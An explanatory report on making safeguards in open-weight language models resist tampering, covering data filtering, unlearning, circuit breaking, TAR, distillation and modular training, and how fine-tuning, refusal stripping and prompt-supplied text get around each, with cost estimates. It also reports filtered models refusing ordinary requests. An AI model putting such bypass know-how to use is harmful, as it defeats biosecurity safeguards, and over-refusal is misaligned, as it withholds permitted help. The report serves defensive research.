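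Developers can also make it much harder to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that push the weights away from predicting the unwanted text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, its one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model that had only been filtered.

Filtering also works better when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after the first 40% of a training run, the effect was about ten times weaker. A developer who filters only the annealing data should therefore expect little effect.

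### OpenAI's disappointing result

The best-known negative result comes from a much more capable model. *gpt oss*, OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight models, states that the company removed hazardous text from their pretraining data with filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

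Wallace and colleagues compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored similarly on general tests but was trained without the same filtering. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide what the models knew. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than expected from its general ability. It didn't, and they concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins". As a possible consolation, they suggested that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on extra biology text.

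This comparison is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears, because it mainly tests halving the biology data, and half of a very large collection can still teach a model most of what the whole would. *Beyond Data Filtering* likewise says that filtering fails when developers find only half of the harmful samples. EleutherAI, by contrast, tried to remove nearly all of the data it targeted. The two models being compared also differ in other ways.

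Still, it is the only one of these experiments on a model that was near the frontier at release, and its tests included harder tasks than recalling facts, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. A small developer shouldn't assume that reducing the amount of biology in the training data will have a measurable effect if the specific material that matters is still there.

### What happens to ordinary biology and medicine

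WMDP-Bio already measures part of what the model loses, because it tests harmless knowledge, some of which a vaccine researcher might need. The main question is how much filtering damages the model beyond the knowledge this benchmark tests.

The loss seems to spread very little to general tests. The strong filter lowered the average score by half a point, and the other two filters in the table raised it. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain came from LAMBADA, an erratic test unrelated to biology. EleutherAI lists the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.1% in one comparison and 51.9% in another. Because the average moves this much for unrelated reasons, it can't reveal a small loss.

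The team also tested high-school and college biology separately and found only minor effects. It left virology and medical genetics out of that measure because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The exclusion is reasonable for checking whether the model retains basic biology, but it omits the legitimate subjects that filtering is most likely to harm.

A loss of medical knowledge would be even harder to see. The team's other MMLU score combines 53 subjects, including law and philosophy, and only a handful are medical. If four medical subjects each lost ten points, the combined score would fall by less than one point.

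But the filters also removed a lot of medical text, including an article on lung transplant rejection. A model trained without such material might be less useful to a doctor, and these tests would barely detect the difference. EleutherAI acknowledges that removing so much data may affect models in ways standard benchmarks miss.

Token filtering should remove less unrelated text than document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, the document filter flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Even so, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, though it did not affect scores in other sciences.

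Multiple-choice scores also don't measure how a model responds when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave fluent, wrong answers. One attributed botulism, a form of poisoning, to bullying and social media. The model trained with document filtering described an eye disease caused by diabetes as a rare shortage of insulin, which a patient could easily believe. A developer who filters out a subject should also train the model to say that it can't help with that subject.

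That training doesn't always work. Rathi and Radford taught their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many other questions. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. A document filter like EleutherAI's may cause the same problem, but that team did not train its models as assistants and so did not test for it.

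### Objection: a model may need bad examples to behave well

Some researchers doubt that filtering makes models safer. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues trained models on data with toxic or otherwise harmful text filtered out. In both studies, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. Both groups suggested that a model has to learn about bad behavior to avoid it.

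EleutherAI tested filtering on harmful requests in general, using two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it complied with harmful requests much more often when the prompt contained examples of a model complying.

It replies that filtering can remove knowledge more easily than tendencies. A specific scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has seen none of them usually can't state it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes only words that are common in ordinary text, and a few examples can show a model how to combine them.

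Rathi and Radford give a related explanation for their success with refusals. A model can easily tell medical vocabulary it was never trained on from vocabulary it knows, whereas toxic text uses familiar words in an unpleasant way. Their token-filtered models could recognize medicine as a whole but were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse questions about the removed subject, but probably not to refuse questions about only one part of it.

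The distinction seems sound and fits most of the evidence, but EleutherAI presents it as a hypothesis. The trouble with refusals after document filtering also suggests that removing knowledge can sometimes make a model's behavior harder to control. For biology, filtering can limit what a model can explain, but the developer still needs other training to influence what it will attempt.

### Objection: a capable model could work out what is missing

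The other objection is that a model with a broad knowledge of chemistry and biology might work out a missing fact from the facts it has, much as a good engineer can design a device without having seen its plans. Preventing this entirely would mean removing so much science, or so much reasoning ability, that few people would want the model.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering makes a model's weights statistically independent of the excluded data, but notes that safe data can still help with the harmful task.

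Much of biology can't be deduced. Whether a particular mutation changes how a virus behaves, or which conditions keep a cell culture alive, depends on details that scientists learned by experiment. A model that reasons well may narrow down the possibilities, but someone would still have to test them in a laboratory. Filtering is therefore better at withholding isolated experimental facts than at preventing help with planning or troubleshooting, where general understanding is very useful.

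Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might become more effective as models grow, then less effective once models can learn a dangerous skill from a few documents the filter missed or from material in the prompt. Even then, they argue, a filtered model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give a monitoring classifier more text to flag. This is a good argument for hosted models but not for private copies, which people can run without a classifier.

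The experiments so far don't show whether reasoning can make up for filtered text. EleutherAI's models and Rathi and Radford's were small and did not reason at length before answering. The gpt-oss models do reason at length, and reducing their biology data had no visible effect. The intervention was weak, which is probably enough to explain that result, but reasoning may also have made up for some of the missing text. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a strong reasoning model twice, with and without thorough filtering, and compare the two versions on problems that can be reasoned out and on facts that have to be remembered.

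## How much tampering can a filtered language model withstand?

EleutherAI's filtered models scored near chance on the fill-in test after their original training. But anyone who downloads one can train it further on text they choose, so for an open-weight model, the scores after that extra training matter more than the scores at release.

### Measuring tamper resistance

To measure tamper resistance, researchers modify a finished model as an attacker might and test it at intervals on the knowledge the safeguard is meant to withhold. They do the same to an unprotected model and compare how the two models' scores change. The usual modification is adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the model on text that contains the withheld knowledge. Researchers measure the amount of tampering in tokens or in steps, where each step processes a small batch of text and adjusts the weights once.

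Some studies report how much training a protected model needs to catch up with an unprotected one. EleutherAI instead fixed the amount of training and checked whether a gap remained. It calls a model tamper-resistant if its WMDP-Bio score is still below the unfiltered model's after tampering. A tamper-robust model would withstand any amount of fine-tuning on good data, which the team does not expect filtering to achieve. Casper and colleagues have a similarly modest aim for the whole field, to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough to deter people.

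These tests can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because a model that withstands one attack may fail against a better one. EleutherAI tuned its attacks to make them as strong as it could, but still thinks other attacks would probably extract more from its models.

Post-training safeguards had done badly on such tests. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on the leading methods for removing harmful capabilities. They found that fine-tuning could undo those methods within 16 steps. They also found that tampering results give a cautious estimate of how well untried prompt attacks would work, so the tests are useful even for models that nobody can download.

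Because the safeguards failed so early, researchers had little reason to run long attacks. EleutherAI lists ten earlier papers that tried to extract dual-use biology knowledge from protected models with at least a billion parameters. The longest fine-tuning run was 3,000 steps, and four of the papers used 20 steps or fewer.

### Ten thousand steps

EleutherAI fine-tuned its models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens from the WMDP-Bio proxy papers. These include the papers behind the test questions, so the simulated attacker had close to ideal training data.

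Every model's score went up, but EleutherAI reports that the filtered models still scored noticeably lower on WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered one at the end. A model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the processing of chosen subjects, returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little tampering. EleutherAI concludes that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training methods it tried. That figure depends on the methods and the measure, though, and Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for document filtering in their comparison.

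The published curves also slightly overstate how well the models resist tampering, because they show the average of four attacks on each model, while a real attacker would keep only the best result. Two of the attacks adjusted all the weights, and the other two adjusted only a small set of added weights.

In another attack, the researchers interfered with the model's internal calculations while it answered, without changing its weights. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the fill-in version. EleutherAI suspects that the interference brought out general tricks for choosing between answers, which is plausible given how many of the test's questions can be guessed. This attack was the only form of tampering in which the filtered models were not the most resistant.

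*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the fine-tuning result less favorably than Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI had. It states that it takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, to "recover the lost performance". O'Brien had written that performance could improve but stayed well below that of the unfiltered model.

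The graphs support O'Brien, since the filtered models are still behind at 10,000 steps, where the graphs end. The team stopped training at 305 million tokens, so we can't tell from the experiment how many more a full recovery would take.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. The filtered models were compared with an unfiltered model that had gone through the same fine-tuning and had also improved. The remaining gap would be smaller if measured against the unfiltered model's original score. But that score was fairly low for a model of this size, so a filtered model that matched it would not necessarily be useful to an attacker.

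### Harmless fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune an open model aren't trying to remove its safeguards. A law firm might train it on contracts, or a games company on its scripts. EleutherAI repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers to test whether ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally restore the filtered knowledge.

Harmless fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge. The models protected only by circuit breaking quickly lost their protection, although the fine-tuning data contained no biothreat text. This makes harmless fine-tuning a very easy attack on such models, since the attacker doesn't have to find any relevant data.

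Post-training methods leave the knowledge in the weights, and further training on almost anything can bring it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same problem in unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget part of its data. By the usual definition, unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without that data, but fine-tuning unlearned models on harmless text tends to bring the forgotten content back. A filtered model is trained from scratch without the data, except for whatever the filter missed, so harmless training has little to revive.

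A vaccine company would have a good reason to fine-tune a filtered model on its own virology papers, and doing so would presumably restore some of the knowledge that filtering had removed. If the company then published the model, it would unintentionally make that knowledge available to anyone who downloaded it.

### Less than $100

The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which anyone can rent by the hour. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the 17 hours as the total for all four attacks on a model. On that reading, one attack that adjusts all the weights needs close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

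EleutherAI's own figures make it possible to check this. In pretraining, its models needed about 8.32 arithmetic operations per weight per token, and each chip managed about 558 trillion operations a second. The attack would then take

8.32 × 6.86 billion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

1.7 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (5.58 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 31,000 seconds ≈ 8.7 hours

on a single chip. The pretraining chips were H100s, which calculate about as fast as H200s, so the estimate of $50 looks right. If the 17 hours were for one attack instead of four, the price would be about $170, which is hardly more of an obstacle.

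The word "reversing" needs the same correction as "recover", because the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after an attack that cost $50. But the practical conclusion changes very little, since even if full recovery took ten times as much training, the compute would cost about $500.

Two other comparisons are just as discouraging for the defender. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training, and building and running the most thorough version of the filter took about 15 times as much compute as one attack. But filtering raises the price of an attack at least 250-fold, to about $50, since stripping a model's refusal training can cost less than $0.20.

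These prices apply to a model with 6.9 billion weights. For the same amount of text, compute grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a model ten times larger would cost about ten times as much to fine-tune. Larger models may also need a different amount of text, but EleutherAI tested only one model size. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models that learn more from each document need more extensive filtering.

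### Is data the real obstacle?

EleutherAI calls 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and doesn't rely on compute as the barrier to tampering. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the machines, code and skill to run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. The tenfold advantage over post-training methods therefore gives less protection in practice than it suggests, if the attacker only needs to run more steps.

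The team believes that good training data may be the bottleneck for an attacker. Its main evidence is that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The team suggests that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect than the fairly harmless substitute in WMDP, because the collector has to know which information matters and whether it is correct.

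This seems partly right, but the $200,000 is a poor guide to an attacker's costs. It paid for collecting papers, but also for more than a thousand expert-written test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. WMDP also covers subjects other than biology, including cybersecurity. The biology papers already existed in the scientific literature, so the work was in choosing them.

Choosing documents also requires much less human labour than it used to. EleutherAI used a Llama model for labelling that would once have taken many biology graduates. AI agents can now spend hours searching a literature, downloading papers and sorting them with little supervision. They make mistakes, but a training set doesn't have to be perfect. Somebody has to do the work only once, because others can copy the finished dataset or a model trained on it.

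However, fine-tuning on public papers can't teach a model everything an attacker might want, because some of it is unpublished and some is practical skill that scientists rarely write down. The WMDP-Bio attack doesn't test this limit, since the benchmark measures knowledge that the supplied papers contain.

It is unknown how much the attack would weaken with worse data. EleutherAI says the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and the effect of training on it is not well understood, and its own attack used only one collection, of unusually high quality. Researchers could measure how much protection the need for data gives by repeating the experiment with proxy papers that an AI agent gathered without expert help, then comparing the scores.

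Maiwald and colleagues attach a similar condition to their estimate, which assumes that a suitable dataset is readily available. They note that this may not always be true and that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model at all. The figure of less than $100 is best read as the price for someone who already has the data and knows how to fine-tune a model with it. Both requirements are still obstacles for a lone amateur, but the data is getting easier for a well-organized group to obtain as agents improve, and the filter does nothing to slow that down.

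### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

In-context retrieval gets around a filter without retraining. To measure how well it works, EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of proxy papers. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question and answer choices. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the right answer.

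The filtered model scored close to chance on closed-book questions, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant text was included in the prompt. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining difference arises because the best answers use knowledge learned in training as well as the supplied text.

The filtered model's success is unsurprising. It can still read English and is familiar with ordinary biology, and the team designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them easily with the abstract at hand. The test also assumes perfect retrieval, so the model always receives the right passage and nothing else. A real search returns irrelevant and contradictory documents, and a useful answer may require combining information from several sources. A model that lacks the background knowledge might do worse under those conditions, which this experiment doesn't test.

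Still, the result means that filtering offers little protection for facts that are easy to look up. Adding certain defenses, including circuit breaking, stopped filtered models from using the supplied passages. But no defense EleutherAI tested, including these combinations, withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together. Fine-tuning can remove a defense added after pretraining, and filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using text in its prompt.

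This weakness can be useful in a hosted model. EleutherAI suggests that a closed developer could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers only for trusted researchers. The host of an open-weight model could do the same on its own service, but anyone running a private copy decides what goes into the prompt.

In a footnote to its 2025 paper, EleutherAI's team argues that retrieval is not a major concern, because a language model probably adds little when a person could find the same information by using the search tool directly.

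### O'Brien's second thoughts

O'Brien has since withdrawn that argument. In autumn 2026, he wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can still fine-tune them on relevant data or supply that data in the prompt. He was somewhat worried that the paper had given a "too rosy picture". The paper reported the weaknesses but presented filtering mainly as a success, and he now thinks it should have put more weight on how an attacker could get around filtering.

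The filtered models did learn proxy knowledge during the attacks, though from a lower starting point. Stephen Casper, who led the study with O'Brien, went beyond this evidence when he said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

O'Brien's main regret is about the footnote. He thinks he relied too much on what chatbots were like in the summer of 2025, when a model with a search tool mostly found and summarized text that its user could have found anyway. By late 2026 he was using a group of Claude agents to run his experiments around the clock. They help him enormously even though he can write code himself, so an assistant that can act on information evidently provides something that access to the information alone does not.

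The argument is persuasive, though his example comes from software, where an agent can run a program and see at once whether it works. In biology, somebody has to do the experiment, and the result may take weeks. Agents probably speed up reading, planning and troubleshooting more than bench work. Nobody has measured how much a filtered model could help with any of this. EleutherAI couldn't have measured it with its models, because they are small and the team never trained them to follow instructions or use tools.

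O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, then fail as models become more capable. He thinks a lasting solution would stop a model both from learning the dangerous knowledge and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and that this will take new science rather than more of the existing techniques. Such a solution would also hinder legitimate research in a way that filtering mostly avoids, because the model couldn't help a vaccine researcher with a pasted-in virology paper that a filtered model could at least read.

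In the tests, the filter still kept the knowledge from coming back under harmless fine-tuning, and it left people without suitable data no quick way to retrieve it from the weights. EleutherAI hopes this is enough against attackers who are short of data. The evidence that it is enough is fairly good, as long as those attackers can't look the information up.

Filtering would probably also reduce the harm from the most common kind of tampering, which trains a model to stop refusing requests but adds little knowledge. If somebody did this to a thoroughly filtered model, it would try to answer questions about dangerous biology but often get the details wrong. To get better answers, people who downloaded it would have to find the right papers and give them to the model, or retrain it themselves.

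## Which other methods make a safeguard hard to remove?

Filtering leaves two gaps that other methods might fill. A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone puts in its prompt, and only a developer who pretrains a model can filter its pretraining data. Many small developers start from a base model already trained on unfiltered text, so they need a method that works on a trained model. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, but most are easy to undo, and the more durable ones cost nearly as much as pretraining.

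### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Unlearning methods start with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested three common versions. The simplest, gradient difference, adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = (prediction error on the retain set) − (prediction error on the forget set)

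The minus sign means that training increases the error on the forget set. Maximum entropy instead trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token when it reads forget text, so that its output is uninformative. RMU, which Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between reading a text and predicting the next token. RMU pushes these activations in a random direction for forget text and keeps them near their original values for retain text.

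Circuit breaking also works on activations. It trains the model so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, which should scramble the information they carried, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. EleutherAI did this by training small sets of weights added at six of the model's layers.

At each step, latent adversarial training searches for a change to the model's activations that brings out the unwanted behavior, then trains the model to behave properly despite that change. When EleutherAI added this to circuit breaking, the model resisted some prompt attacks better but otherwise performed about the same.

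These methods all work well until someone changes the weights. Che and colleagues applied eight of them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, using at most 1,600 short excerpts from each set. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, and the treated models scored between 24% and 32%, where guessing gives 25%. Circuit breaking gave the best balance, scoring 26% and losing only three points on general knowledge, but the most effective tampering attack raised its WMDP-Bio score back to 66%. For six of the eight methods, a single adjustment of the weights raised the score by more than 25 points.

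### TAR, or training against simulated attacks

One of the eight methods did resist these short attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had tried to train for tamper resistance directly. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, begins with ordinary unlearning. The training program then fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how the attacked version responds to hazardous text, and uses the result to adjust the weights from before the attack. It repeats this 750 times, which adds up to about 48,000 steps of simulated attack. For biology, the objective was

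total loss = 4 × (hazard loss after a simulated attack) + 1 × (loss on ordinary text)

How hard a safeguard is to remove depends heavily on how the developer defines the hazard loss. When the team rewarded a high prediction error after the attack, the model's error jumped in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. Rewarding uncertain, evenly spread predictions worked better, and eventually stopped the simulated attacker from making progress at any of its 64 steps.

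On the same Llama model, TAR held the average WMDP-Bio score to 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, typically of 500 steps. Models protected by four other methods averaged between 61% and 66%. But TAR also cut the score on general subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Reducing the weight on the hazard loss from 4 to 1 kept the general score at 62.5% but let the average WMDP-Bio score after attacks rise to 39.9%.

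These figures understate the damage, because a multiple-choice test can miss that a model no longer writes well. When Che and colleagues tested conversation, their TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model. They concluded that its resistance to fine-tuning was unremarkable, since a model that has lost most of its abilities has little left for an attacker to recover.

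### Why the early claims weakened

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise, another 2024 method, which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. They used the published models and, at first, the original code.

The original RepNoise tests always presented the attack's training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings they tried, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. The results varied widely, and the most successful run of each attack raised the WMDP-Bio score above 60%, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again. The published results fell within the range of the new ones,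 which suggests they were genuine but came from runs that happened to favor the defense.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a software library that overrode their random settings, so the test attacks used only orderings that had already occurred during training. In their corrected paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, down from up to 5,000 in the first version.

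Scores also depended on how the questions were asked. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's normal chat format and judged its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues found that they had accidentally included hazardous text in their retain set, and trained a new model without it. The new model no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

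Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contained nothing TAR was meant to remove, also restored much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge. Qi and colleagues therefore advise against describing such methods as removing information. They prefer claims like the rating on a household safe, which may certify only that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Single test runs were still producing unreliable comparisons between defenses in November 2026. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a defense called BECON, which lost to RepNoise in two comparisons based on one run each. Over three runs of the first comparison, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5 (lower is better). In the second comparison, the two methods had nearly the same average, but BECON's results again varied much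 less.

Casper and colleagues report that the best post-training methods resist several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when outsiders test them, although the methods' inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They note that methods like TAR train against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggest using a wider variety of attacks or training against them for longer, perhaps during pretraining. They also acknowledge that post-training methods may have fundamental limits.

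Tests of tamper resistance have improved more than the defenses have. *TamperBench* (2026) is a free toolkit for running these tests, so a small developer no longer has to design them alone. Its makers used it to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Few developers report such tests, however. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning tests are not enough by themselves, because people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

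### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

Circuit breaking works well against prompt-based attacks but badly against fine-tuning, and filtering has roughly the opposite strengths, so EleutherAI combined them. Circuit breaking fixed the filtered models' partial vulnerability to prompts that showed 16 solved questions before the real one. It also helped against direct interference with activations, a weak point of filtering. Most usefully, it kept models from answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. It improved resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

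The combination still fails when someone both fine-tunes the model and supplies the relevant text. Even harmless fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, so a developer should apply circuit breaking after all other training. A customer who adapts the model later will probably remove the safeguard without noticing. In an open-weight model, circuit breaking mainly protects against people who use the weights without modifying them.

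EleutherAI also hoped to strengthen filtering by teaching models false biology, though their scores on proxy knowledge often went up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered scientific papers to produce two kinds of false document, one with changes that a non-expert would not notice and the other with radical changes and repeated references to high-school cell biology. The models seemed to relearn the true material slightly more slowly under attack, but EleutherAI found no convincing advantage over filtering alone. This surprised the team because Anthropic had reported success with false documents in an earlier proof of concept.

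Casper and colleagues describe wider problems with planting false beliefs. The beliefs may not carry over to new contexts, they can interfere with other safeguards, and changing one belief can disturb others. A public model trained this way would also mislead honest users, who couldn't tell which facts the developer had changed.

### Distilling the model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to show why unlearning is shallow. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the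 English-only model.

A developer can take advantage of this by making a model unlearn a subject in the usual way and then training a fresh model on its predictions, a step called distillation. Those predictions no longer reveal the unwanted knowledge, so very little of it is passed on. In some of the tests, the fresh model resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

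Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much of the old model to destroy, and β to set the strength of the noise. Distillation then restores the model's useful abilities. A larger α makes the safeguard more durable, but distillation then takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the method produced a model as tamper-resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking every document.

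These experiments were small. EleutherAI notes that the models had at most 500 million weights and that the attacks stopped at 500 steps. Korean is also easier to separate from English than hazardous virology is from ordinary biology, although the method also made unlearning more durable on the WMDP tests.

Even if the saving held for larger models, distillation would still be expensive. EleutherAI's figures imply that training one of its 6.9-billion-weight models took about 15,600 chip-hours, or $78,000 at $5 an hour. With the same saving, distilling an unlearned version would cost roughly $47,000 to $62,000. But many developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Unlearning the hazardous subject first would add little to their costs, which makes unlearning before distilling the most promising of the methods for existing models.

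### Confining knowledge to removable parts

In ordinary training, every document can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed blocking some of these changes, depending on the document, so that text on a chosen subject alters only a chosen part of the network. The developer can delete that part later.

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes an improved version that reserves a few units in each layer for the hazardous subject. Documents labelled hazardous change only the reserved units. For documents labelled safe, the training program switches those units off so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Documents with uncertain labels train the whole network. After training, the program sets the weights of the reserved units to zero.

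Labelling errors do less harm with routing than with filtering. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it. With routing, the reserved units have already specialised in the subject, so a missed document mostly changes those units, and the developer removes most of what the document taught by deleting them.

The researchers tested this version by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the routed model had lost more biology than models trained on filtered text, though it needed about 6% more compute to reach that level. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU and between 85 and 92 million after filtering. Routing was about as tamper-resistant as filtering, and its main advantage was a better trade-off between removing biology and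 keeping general ability when the labels were imperfect.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, called GRAM, adds small modules next to the main block in each layer. They used one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The layer adds up the results:

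output = main block + m₁ × virology module + m₂ × cybersecurity module + …

Each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if not. Four modules give 16 possible models from one training run, including an unrestricted model with all four and a restricted one with none. Filtering would require a separate training run for each model.

A developer could therefore host the unrestricted model for vetted researchers and publish a restricted copy, which isn't possible with a single filtered model. The developer would have to delete the virology module from the published files, because a downloader could turn a disabled module back on. The unrestricted version would also need protection from theft, since a leak would make the virology module public.

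GRAM performed about as well as filtering when all the data had correct labels, and better when half the data had no labels. In the second case, the restricted 800-million-weight model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Both figures are high partly because much of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is general knowledge of language. The gap between restricted and ordinary models grew with size in models of up to five billion weights.

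The evidence on tampering is more limited. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what EleutherAI used, and they expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

The researchers also tested a simpler alternative to GRAM that may suit small developers better. The developer trains a base model on filtered text, then teaches each sensitive subject to a separate adapter, a small set of added weights. This worked about as well as GRAM with one adapter at a time, but worse with several. A developer should also be able to add adapters to somebody else's filtered base model, publishing the base and keeping a virology adapter, for example, private.

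Adapters can't confine knowledge that a base model already has. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adds two adapters to an existing model and routes unwanted behavior into one. But the method applies to behavior learned during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, not to facts learned in pretraining.

### What each method requires

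| Method | Main cost | Public materials | Usable on someone else's base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | A short fine-tuning run | Code from Lee and colleagues; 64 treated models from Che and colleagues | Yes |
| Circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training | A short fine-tuning run | Protected models from EleutherAI | Yes |
| TAR | Eight A100 chips for an eight-billion-weight model, and a large loss of general ability | Code and models from Tamirisa and colleagues | Yes |
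| False documents | Rewriting thousands of papers, then further training | EleutherAI's prompts | In principle, but without proven benefit |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Up to 60–80% of the compute for retraining | Code from Lee and colleagues | Yes, with enough compute and general text |
| Removable parts | About 6% more pretraining compute in one experiment | Code for the version in *Beyond Data Filtering* | No, except for subjects taught later through adapters |

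For a small developer, the choice of base model matters more than the choice of method. The affordable methods only hide the knowledge in an unfiltered base, and Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Circuit breaking costs just as little on a filtered base, and the filtering remains when someone removes the circuit breaking.

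## Does data filtering protect open biological models?

Data filtering is a good foundation for safeguards in language models. It has worked less well in biological foundation models, which developers train mainly on biological sequences such as proteins or genomes.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists can write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, typically by filling in hidden letters. A genome model learns from the four letters of DNA, usually by predicting the next one. The best-known open genome model is Evo 2, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. It has versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights, and the larger one trained on 9.3 trillion letters. Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation in a gene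 linked to breast cancer is harmful, and it can write new DNA as long as a small bacterial genome. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, it has also helped scientists design working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't.

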